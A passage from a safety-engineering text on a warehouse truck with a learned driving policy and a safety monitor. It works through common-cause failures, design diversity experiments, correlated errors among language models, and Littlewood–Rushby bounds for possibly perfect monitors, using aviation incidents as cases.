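The truck's policy and its scanner are different kinds of channel, so it is unclear which failure rate beta should multiply. The policy may make 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour, while the scanner breaks down 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. A beta of five per cent gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with the first rate and 10⁻⁷ with the second, which differ by a factor of 250. The field data provide no reason to choose either rate. They come from groups of similar components, mostly hardware that had stopped working properly, whereas a policy can make a dangerous move when nothing is broken.

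The timing also differs. If one cause disables two identical scanners, nobody is hurt unless a demand arrives before the next test. But when the same cause makes the policy drive towards a person and stops the scanner from detecting them, the demand arrives with the failure, so the factor LT/2 no longer applies.

Ma and colleagues raise a similar problem with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where one failure can affect several components that do different jobs. They recommend representing each such dependency explicitly in the risk model instead of relying on the parametric methods used for redundant hardware.

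### The dependent fraction

For a controller and monitor, the useful quantity is the dependent fraction, c. When the cause of a demand also disables the monitor, the monitor always misses. On all other demands it misses with its own probability m₀, so its overall miss probability is

m = c + (1 − c) × m₀.

For the truck's stop, m₀ is 10⁻³, and the policy's allowance falls as it did for moves outside the scanner's scope. The last column shows the allowance if the engineers reduce the stop's own miss probability tenfold, to 10⁻⁴.

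| Dependent fraction | Overall miss probability | Allowed dangerous moves per hour | Allowance with a tenfold better stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 0.011 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 0.101 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

With no dependence, making the stop ten times more reliable gives the policy ten times the allowance. At a dependent fraction of 1%, the same improvement raises the allowance by only about 9%, and at 10%, by less than 1%. In those two cases, the engineers would do better to spend their money on removing a shared cause than on a more reliable scanner.

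The dependent fraction and the fraction outside the scanner's scope add together if they cover different moves. If 1% of dangerous moves are outside the scope and a different 1% have a cause that also disables the scanner, the allowance is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Engineers should also track shared causes as a rate, because c depends on everything else the policy does wrong. If shared causes produce s dangerous moves per hour and the policy makes r in total, the branch meets its share when

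s + (r − s) × m₀ ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The value of s cannot exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷, however good the policy and stop are otherwise. In the fault tree, these moves go directly under the OR gate, along with moves outside the scanner's scope.

Suppose the policy makes 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour, of which 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour come from shared causes. The dependent fraction is 0.4%, and the branch just meets its share. If an update halves the rate of dangerous moves but leaves the shared causes untouched, the dependent fraction doubles to 0.8%, even though the truck is slightly safer. A team that kept using 0.4% would calculate 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour, when the true figure is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

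### What the policy and the scanner can share

To estimate s, engineers have to look for specific causes. Two channels can also err on the same difficult scene without sharing any part, and this search will not reveal that. The example causes below are invented for the truck.

| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The policy steers by the safety scanner, and dirt on its window hides a person from both | Separate sensors that work on different physical principles |
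| Power | A voltage dip corrupts the policy's output and freezes the stop circuit | Separate supplies, and brakes that engage when power fails |
| Clock | A timing error makes old readings look current to both | A separate timer that stops the truck when fresh readings cease |
| Map | A missing doorway makes the policy speed up and the scanner select a short protective field | A stop circuit that does not use the map |
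| Calibration | One faulty procedure misaligns the policy's camera and the scanner | Different procedures and staff, with checks against a fixed target |
| Actuator | Worn brakes defeat both the policy's braking and the protective stop | A second brake, and tests with a full load |
| Operating assumptions | Both designs assume a dry floor, so the policy brakes late and the field is too short | Measurement of braking distance, with a lower speed limit when it grows |
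| Requirements | The specification omits people on scooters, so the policy has no training for them and the field is too short for their speed | A separate hazard analysis for the monitor |
| Training or validation data | The same recordings train the policy and tune the scanner's filter, and none shows dark clothing | Separate data, including scenes chosen to challenge the monitor |

The truck's brakes already have their own branch in the fault tree, so the engineers should leave brake failures out of c. Morikawa and Matsubara propose using different teams and different training data for redundant learned components, which would also help when the monitor contains a learned part.

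The Norwegian records contain examples of several of these causes. In the clearest one, which involves power, a plant shut down during a fire and some of its emergency valves closed too slowly. They all drew hydraulic power from one unit, which had recently returned from a complete overhaul, and air left in the lines had probably slowed them. Each valve might have looked like an independent barrier on a diagram. Hauge and colleagues recommend that reliability models ideally treat such a unit as a separate source of failure, as the truck's fault tree does with the brakes.

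Because of a mistake in a test procedure, one gas detector and possibly about ten more were miscalibrated. Repeating the faulty procedure more often would not have helped. In another case, four gas detectors froze at one reading without raising an alarm, and staff noticed only by chance.

The actuators on four shutdown valves were too weak to close them without help from pipeline pressure. Tests under normal pressure would have missed the weakness, just as testing the truck's brakes with empty forks could miss a problem that appears only under a full load.

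Other failures came from errors in design or documentation. One group of 11 valves were a type that opens on failure, but the application needed valves that close. Nine level transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit their vessels, and two more gave wrong readings because their data sheet contained incorrect values. An incorrect map could cause a similar error in a truck. These cases are good evidence that such causes occur. Because they all involved similar components, however, they are poor evidence of how often such causes would affect a policy and its scanner together.

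Using different technology for the two channels is an obvious defence, but Hauge and colleagues warn that it can introduce new errors, because technicians become less familiar with each device when a plant has many kinds. In the American data, Ma and Kvarfordt found that changes to maintenance were the leading defence, ahead of greater diversity. The warehouse may therefore benefit more from a careful cleaning and calibration routine than from a second brand of scanner.

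Estimating the rate of each shared cause shows which defence to add first. Suppose the engineers estimate that shared causes produce 8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous moves per hour: 4 × 10⁻⁷ from map errors, 3 × 10⁻⁷ from calibration and 10⁻⁷ from power. This total exceeds the branch's allocation, so improving the scanner's own reliability cannot bring the design within it. If the engineers stop using the map to select the protective field, the scanner can catch the moves that map errors cause. The remaining shared causes then use 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the allocation, which leaves room for the policy to make about 10⁻⁴ other dangerous moves per hour. Fixing only the power supply would leave the shared causes at 7 × 10⁻⁷, still above the allocation.

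## Why separately built channels fail on the same inputs

Some scenes are hard for both the truck's policy and its monitor, so their failures would not be independent even if the two shared no parts. For example, a person in dark clothes crouching beside a pallet is hard to pick out with either a camera or a laser.

### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed this effect in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the machine acts on the majority answer. Their model uses a probability distribution over all the programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, the *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this distribution fails on x. A finished program is deterministic, so the probability reflects uncertainty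 about which program a team will produce.

If two teams never communicate, their programs are separate draws, and both fail on x with probability θ(x)². On any given input, then, the failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability for the next input is an average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product engineers would get by assuming independence. The variance is positive unless practically every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

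Suppose two channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ on 99% of inputs and with probability 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Each channel then fails on 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.1 × 10⁻³ of all inputs, and the product for the pair is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true joint probability is

0.99 × (10⁻⁴)² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴,

about 83 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the hard inputs. If one channel has failed, there is a 91% chance that the input was hard, so the other channel fails 9.1% of the time instead of 0.11%.

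Making the channels better on ordinary inputs helps the pair much less than it helps each channel. If each channel failed on 1% of ordinary inputs, it would fail on 1.1% of all inputs, and both would fail together on 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ of them. Cutting the ordinary failure rate from 1% to 0.01% makes each channel fail a tenth as often overall but only halves the joint failures, so the probability that the second channel fails when the first does rises from 1.8% to 9.1%.

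Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could measure the difficulty function for a new project, because doing so would take many separately written programs. This objection is weaker for learned channels, because a team can retrain a network fifty times from different random starting values and count how many copies fail on each scene. However, the count would cover only the variation between training runs, and a network with a different design or different training images might fail on other scenes.

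### When the channels find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each channel come from its own method of development, with its own difficulty function. The joint probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the two functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

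For the truck, let A be the policy, B the monitor and each input a scene. The miss probability concerns only scenes in which the policy makes a dangerous move, so dividing the joint probability by E[θ_A] gives

m = E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / E[θ_A].

The first term is the monitor's failure rate over all scenes, which a test on randomly chosen scenes would measure. The table uses the failure probabilities from the example, but the 1% of scenes that are hard can differ between the policy and the monitor. The last column assumes that the policy's dangerous moves keep the same distribution over scenes as their rate changes.

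| Monitor's hard scenes that are also hard for the policy | Probability that both fail | Compared with the product | Miss probability | Allowed dangerous moves per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 83 times higher | 9.1% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 times higher | 0.93% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Equal | 0.11% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| None | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 times lower | 0.019% | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |

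Chance alone would produce a 1% overlap, which gives a covariance of zero. With less overlap, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent channels would. This could happen if the policy relied on a camera that worked poorly in the dark, while the monitor used a laser that worked as well in the dark as in the light but worked poorly on black cloth in any light.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that engineers are unlikely to achieve a negative covariance, but that the Eckhardt and Lee result is then the worst case. This is because 2θ_Aθ_B can never exceed θ_A² + θ_B², so a mixed pair is never worse, on average, than the mean of two pairs that each use one method throughout.

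The covariance is also zero if just one channel finds every input equally hard, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) note in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*. A monitor that stopped the truck at random in 5% of scenes would meet this condition. Its failures would be independent of any policy's, but it would miss 95% of the dangerous moves.

Bishop and colleagues also give a worst-case calculation for engineers who know one difficulty function but not the other. They developed it for a nuclear reactor's protection system, in which one channel contained software and the other only hardware. The engineers could sort demands into fewer than 20 types and estimate the hardware's failure probability for each, but they had only an overall figure for the software. The calculation assigns as much of the software's failure probability as possible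 to the type of demand that the hardware handles worst, then to the next worst, until none is left.

Engineers would usually understand the truck's monitor better than its policy. Suppose they know that the monitor misses 10% of hard scenes, which make up 1% of all scenes, and that the policy makes a dangerous move in 1.1 × 10⁻³ of all scenes. The policy's dangerous moves could all occur in hard scenes, so the worst-case miss probability is 10%, close to the 9.1% in the table's first row.

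The method assumes that all scenes of one type are equally hard for the monitor. If the monitor misses everyone in black and nobody else, and a tenth of the hard scenes contain someone in black, its average miss rate for hard scenes is 10%. But if the policy's mistakes involve the same people, the monitor's true miss probability on those mistakes could exceed 90%.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

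The best-known test of independence dates from the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson describe it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch program from a single specification. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran them all on one million inputs, drawn from a usage profile that Boeing staff considered realistic.

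In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six versions never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. Groups of three versions, deciding by majority vote, failed on an average of 4 × 10⁻⁵ of inputs. A majority fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input, and independent versions with this average reliability would do so on at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ of inputs. Coincident failures were therefore more than 20 times as common as independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level.

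Many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson eventually traced the connection between them to the function each program had to compute for a given input. Some inputs require a hard calculation that programmers can get wrong in several ways.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate, and the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. They cited their own study, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair, and argued that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults reported in the experiment.

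Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry check for the experiment, and that the programmers had already tested their own work. Their specification was short because it left out algorithms, while the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many, which left its programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the published UCLA results did not include a test for that.

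The reply is convincing on the main question, and a NASA experiment led by Eckhardt supports it. That experiment ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.02%. Independent failures would give a group rate of at most about 0.011%, so the observed rate was only about twice as high. The increase in failures from dependence can evidently differ tenfold between two similar experiments, so neither figure would be safe to use for another machine.

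Extra versions still helped. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average group of three was about 17 times more reliable than the average single version. Littlewood and colleagues point out, however, that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. They also cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which professionals built a system to commercial standards, with a second version that took over when a check rejected the first version's result. This setup masked about 70% of the first version's failures. If the truck's monitor caught only 70% of the policy's dangerous moves, its miss probability would be 30%, and the policy's allowance would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous moves per hour.

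### Shared errors among language models

Trained models are easier to compare than handwritten programs because researchers can put the same questions to dozens of them. Several recent studies have done this with language models. The studies used multiple-choice exams, which are very different from work in a warehouse, so their results are useful here mainly as evidence that separate companies can produce models with similar weaknesses.

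*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a benchmark collection called HELM, two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, although the paper found no public statement of a direct relationship between them. Buying from two suppliers apparently doesn't guarantee getting two different models.

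More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, as did models with shared characteristics. The difficulty model predicts the first result, because a model that gets the ordinary questions right has mostly hard ones left to get wrong. The characteristics the paper examined explain 34% to 62% of the variation in error agreement, so a team that chose its models by those characteristics would still leave much of the overlap uncontrolled.

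*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on about one in 60. If each model had failed independently on half of the questions, all 15 would have failed on only about one in 33,000.

A majority vote among the 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of this gap may come from giving weaker models a vote. But Eckhardt and Lee's model also shows that adding voters makes the majority less accurate on questions that most models get wrong, even though it helps on questions that most get right. If each model has a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 15 is wrong 79% of the time.

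The relevant measure for a controller and its monitor is how often both fail on the same input, because their joint failure causes harm even if their mistakes differ. Agreement on the wrong answer matters for a vote, but it doesn't measure how often both fail. Two models could agree in 99% of their joint errors and still rarely be wrong together.

A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It pairs repeated answers from two models and divides the number of pairs in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. The paper compares this ratio with a baseline that uses each model's own error rate, so that two weak models do not look correlated merely because both are often wrong. If every joint failure is counted, the ratio for the two channels in the worked example would be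 4.8%, compared with 0.055% if they failed independently.

Low confidence is not a reliable warning of shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both were usually confident, with average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78. The main comparison included only 12 shared wrong answers, which was not significantly more than expected by chance, and some of the questions may have been faulty. Still, a monitor that intervened only when a model was unsure would probably have missed many of these errors.

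### Which differences reduce the overlap

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, using different programmers did not prevent separately written versions of a program from failing on the same inputs. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. Faults in the version written by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures on the same inputs as faults in the version written by a student with none.

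Giving the channels slightly different inputs can help a lot or hardly at all. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs on which the 27 programs had failed, then ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues also report that two copies of the same software on loosely coupled Tandem computers tolerated 82% of software failures, because the copies were rarely in exactly the same state. This suggests that a second camera half a metre from the first might prevent failures caused by a reflection, but would do little when the network fails to recognise a person from any angle.

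Using a different type of sensor is a stronger measure, but it also works only against some causes. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues separate changes in image quality from changes in what the image shows. A backup sensor can help when the first one is faulty. It does not solve the problem when a pedestrian detector trained on summer scenes has to detect people in winter coats, because a second detector with the same gap in its training may fail in the same way. For that problem, Ferreira and colleagues suggest looking for features that stay the same, such as faces instead of whole bodies.

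Changing the monitor's task in this way looks the most promising to me. The truck's scanner reacts to any obstacle, so an unusual coat, costume or posture doesn't matter unless the material reflects too little light. Engineers have long used the same idea in nuclear plants. Littlewood and Rushby note that one protection channel may rely on temperature and another on pressure. Some scenes are still hard for both the policy and the scanner, but far fewer than for two networks that both try to recognise people.

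### A learned monitor watching a learned controller

A monitor that is itself a neural network loses much of this advantage. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe how to build one for a network that recognises road signs. They make many copies of a set of clear photographs, adding a different amount of haze and blur to each copy. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and give all its images the same label based on the result. Above 70%, the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a human. The monitor, a second neural network, learns to predict the label from the image.

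The design is partly intended to produce a negative covariance, because the monitor learns from the conditions in which this classifier does badly. But its training omits conditions that nobody anticipated. If a sticker covers part of a sign in clear weather, the classifier may misread the sign, while the monitor receives a sharp image and predicts normal operation. Both networks also use the same camera input.

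The labels limit the monitor too, because each one applies to a whole set of images. A set on which the classifier is 75% accurate counts as normal, so even a monitor that predicted every label perfectly would raise no alarm for the quarter of the images that the classifier gets wrong. The monitor can detect when driving conditions have become poor, which is useful for choosing a speed but doesn't identify individual mistakes. Vardal and colleagues also propose rebuilding the monitor after retraining the classifier.

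Tests of other monitors for learned classifiers are discouraging. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tested three approaches on 79 datasets with unfamiliar objects, noise, anomalies, shifted conditions and deliberate attacks. The monitors were no more accurate than one that decided at random. The study is five years old and newer methods may do better, but it shows that a sophisticated-looking monitor can deserve almost no credit in the risk budget.

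Suppose the warehouse has to choose between a learned monitor and a simple one. The learned monitor misses only 0.11% of all scenes, but it tends to fail on the same scenes as the policy, as in the first row of the table. The simple monitor misses 1% of scenes, however hard they are for the policy. In a test on randomly chosen scenes, the learned monitor's miss rate would be about one-ninth of the simple one's. But on scenes where the policy makes a dangerous move, the learned monitor misses 9.1% and the simple one still misses 1%. The policy's allowance is therefore 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous moves per hour with the learned monitor and 5 × 10⁻⁵ with the simple one. The warehouse should compare the monitors on the policy's own mistakes, collected in simulation if necessary.

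## Monitors simple enough to be free of design faults

A monitor with no design faults would stop the policy's dangerous moves in hard scenes as well as easy ones, so it would not matter which scenes were hard for the policy. Nobody can be certain that a monitor has no faults, but Littlewood and Rushby found that engineers can use the probability that it has faults to get a useful limit on the probability of system failure.

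### The question at Sizewell B

Littlewood and Rushby's idea grew out of the Sizewell B reactor, whose protection systems one of them helped assess in the early 1990s. Unlike the software-based primary system, the secondary system was so simple that one could plausibly claim it had no design faults. Regulators might accept that this was highly probable, though hardly that it was certain. Littlewood and Rushby wanted to combine that probability with the primary system's failure probability.

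A channel is called *perfect* if it never fails at its critical safety task, however long it operates. Perfection is less demanding than correctness, which requires meeting every detail of the specification. For example, a stop circuit that logs the wrong date can still be perfect. The definition excludes failures from worn-out hardware, so engineers have to add those to the calculation separately.

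### Why the two probabilities multiply

Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would make it fail.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A works or B is perfect, at least one channel brings the plant to a safe state.
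2. An imperfect B might still handle the demand on which A fails. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for this and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. For someone who knows pA and pB, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. B's imperfection is a fact about the whole channel and does not change from one demand to another. The two events are therefore independent, and

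P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The formula needs no term for the covariance of difficulty, but it would if 10⁻² were instead the fraction of demands on which B fails.

The assumption in step 2 makes the limit pessimistic, since it gives no credit to a monitor with even one obscure flaw. A learned monitor therefore gets almost no credit. For example, a neural network that recognises people will almost certainly fail on some image, so its pB is close to 1.

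As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the randomness in pB comes from which program a team happens to produce. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, illustrate the independence with two urns, one containing the possible demands and the other containing the programs that a given development process could have produced. Which program is drawn from the second urn has no effect on which demand is drawn from the first.

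Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for pB, the probability that the channel is imperfect, if the channel is simple and thoroughly analysed. The best evidence of perfection is a formal specification of the safety properties and a machine-checked proof that the design satisfies them. Engineers can also generate the monitor automatically from the specification. Tests support the claim only if they find no failures. A single failure during the final assessment shows that the channel is imperfect, and the team has to replace it.

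In practice, assessors do not know pA and pB, and their beliefs about the two can be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misread the requirements, assessors may start to doubt B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a shared fault defeats both channels, for a total of about C + pA × pB. They set C to 10⁻⁵, a figure taken from regulators' claim limits. With the values above, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, uses a pB ten times smaller and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Once the product is as small as C, more work on the monitor reduces the total very little.

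### The version for a controller and its monitor

A reactor's protection system waits for a demand, but the truck's policy drives all the time and occasionally makes a dangerous move. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby apply the same three steps to a very short interval of time and divide by its length. The result is a rate:

rate of missed failures ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

FA is the controller's failure rate, and PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching those failures. M1 is the rate of missed failures from mechanisms that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. FA and PB1 exclude these shared mechanisms.

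The policy's branch has a share of 5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour. If M1 is 10⁻⁷ and PB1 is 10⁻³, the policy may make

(5 × 10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻³ = 4 × 10⁻⁴

dangerous moves per hour, or one every 2,500 hours. If M1 is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the shared mechanisms use the whole share and the policy gets nothing, however good the monitor's design.

The engineers still have to add the scanner's breakdowns. At this rate of dangerous moves, breakdowns would contribute about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful collisions per hour if the scanner were tested every 1,000 hours, enough to put the branch well over its share. Testing it every shift reduces their contribution to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

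The formula for false trips is similar:

rate of false trips ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2.

M2 covers false trips from shared mechanisms. PB2 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can cause false trips, and FB2 is how often it would trip falsely if it had one. The controller's failure rate does not appear because the monitor can trip falsely even when the policy is driving perfectly.

The truck's budget allows 0.01 false trips per hour. If a dirty shared sensor causes 0.004 per hour and a flawed monitor would add two per hour, PB2 has to be 0.003 or lower. Where a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely trip falsely (FB2 of about 10⁻³), a PB2 of about 10⁻³ is enough.

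### A warning that shared logic suppressed

On 8 February 2005, about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London, one of the four engines on a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 ran down. A few minutes later another began to lose power. The pilots opened valves that let the engines draw on other tanks. The second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines. There was plenty of fuel on board, but the fuel had stopped moving automatically into the tanks that fed those two engines.

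*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the official British investigation, describes two fuel-control computers, one acting as master. The master's outputs failed, so its commands never reached the fuel system and its warnings never reached the crew. It may have remained master because the other computer was in even worse condition. Shortly after take-off, the crew saw a fault message for one of the computers and tried unsuccessfully to reset it. They received no fuel warnings for the rest of the flight.

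A separate device measured the fuel and could give a low-level warning. But the flight warning computer ignored this device whenever it classed at least one of the two fuel computers as working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer had better data. The rule made the independent warning depend on the state of the computers it was meant to back up. An engineer who multiplied the failure rate of the fuel computers by the probability of a flaw in the low-level sensor would have missed this failure, which belongs in M1.

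The warehouse's staff could make the same mistake if, tired of false trips, they made the stop circuit ignore the scanner whenever the policy's computer reported that it was working normally. The computer would report this during almost every dangerous move, because a policy can misjudge a scene even when nothing is broken. M1 would rise to nearly 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 800 times the branch's share.

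The investigators recommended letting the separate device always trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would also have the monitor check for a wrong distribution of fuel between the tanks instead of a low level in an engine's tank. The wrong distribution would have shown up early in the flight, whereas a low level appears late, and checking for it seems unlikely to cause false alarms. They advise taking such properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the requirements for individual components, because critical software usually meets those requirements and the mistake is often in the requirements themselves.

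### A monitor that worked as specified

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, slowed near West Palm Beach, Florida, until its stall warning sounded, and the pilots lost control. The aircraft rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, leaving the pilots with only the standby instruments.

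The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the American accident investigators, explains why the screens went blank. The computers that drew the displays checked their input for unreliable data. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they treated the reading as suspect, reset themselves and ran a self-test. On Flight 903 the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The NTSB recommended changing the software so that an upset would not trigger a reset.

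The monitor had no flaw in the sense of PB2, because it did what its designers had specified. But the property they chose to monitor, implausible data, was a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect. It also produces false alarms at the worst possible time, since an aircraft rolls that fast only when it is already in trouble. Averaging the harm over all false trips would hide this. Littlewood and Rushby use the worst-case harm instead, and they conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for this system.

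### How well the property matches the danger

Littlewood and Rushby reject widening PB1 to include the choice of property. How well a property matches the real danger varies from one occasion to the next, so the match is a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

The scanner's rule is to stop the truck when it receives a strong enough reflection from inside the protective field. The danger is a person in the truck's path. If the two differ in a fraction q of dangerous moves, for example because dark clothing reflects too little light, the requirement becomes

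M1 + FA × (PB1 + q) ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

With M1 at 10⁻⁷ and both PB1 and q at 10⁻³, the policy's allowance halves to 2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour. If q is 10⁻², the allowance is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and proving that the stop circuit has no design faults would raise it only to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

A person who is hard for the scanner to detect may also be hard for the policy to detect, so q reintroduces the dependence that the proof removed. This seriously weakens the argument for any monitor that has to perceive the world, even if its software is flawless.

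The argument works much better for an interlock that checks the machine's own state. To prevent the earlier example of a pallet sliding off in a fast turn, the interlock needs only the fork height, steering angle and truck speed, which simple sensors measure directly. Suppose 1% of the policy's 4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour are of this kind. Without an interlock, they could cause 4 × 10⁻⁶ harmful collisions per hour, eight times the branch's share. With an interlock whose probability of imperfection is as high as 10⁻², and with negligible M1 and q, the rate falls to 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

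A perfect interlock also remains perfect when the team retrains the policy, provided the new policy stays within the conditions the interlock's specification assumes. A measured miss probability may no longer hold after retraining, because the new policy may make different mistakes.

### One flaw in every truck

A PB1 of 10⁻³ means that the assessors give a probability of 1 in 1,000 that this monitor's design contains a fault. It is not the fraction of dangerous moves that the monitor misses. Any fault in the design would be present in every truck in the fleet.

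A fleet of 100 trucks, each working 5,000 hours a year at 4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous moves per hour, makes 200 dangerous moves a year. A monitor that missed one in 1,000 at random would let through an average of 0.2 a year, with about an 18% chance of at least one harmful collision in any year. For a possibly perfect monitor, the formula also gives an average of 0.2, but this average combines a 99.9% chance of no collisions from design faults with a 0.1% chance of up to 200 a year.

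Adding trucks with the same monitor does not reduce the doubt about its design. If the warehouse gave half the fleet a different monitor with the same PB1, a flaw in one design would affect only 50 trucks, but the chance that some trucks had a flawed monitor would nearly double.

People would notice within days if a monitor missed every dangerous move, but a flaw that affected only 1% of those moves would be harder to recognise. It would cause about two harmful collisions a year across the fleet, four times the system target, and the first might look like bad luck. A target set as an average hourly rate does not distinguish between these risks, so the warehouse has to decide separately whether it can accept a small chance that every truck has the same flaw.

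### When the assessors doubt both figures

Choosing C is difficult, and researchers have since tried to do without it. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) ask the assessor only for a claim about each channel and a level of confidence in that claim. They then assume the worst-case dependence between the two beliefs.

The result can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The upper limit on the average probability of system failure is then about 0.05, because the two 5% doubts may coincide, and the stated confidence levels allow that in this case A always fails and B is imperfect.

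The limit falls sharply if the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB is below 10⁻¹, but that certainty is hard to justify. With those bounds, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, although their worked example gives 10⁻⁵.

They also consider an assessor who is certain only that the average values of pA and pB do not exceed 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², and they calculate a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶. This is too low. The assessor's beliefs are consistent with a chance of nearly one in 100,000 that A always fails and B is also imperfect, which would make the system's average probability of failure nearly 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues calculate 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the same beliefs plus a small allowance for B. Their figure is safe but of little use, because the assessor's belief about A alone already limits the system's average probability of failure to 10⁻⁵.

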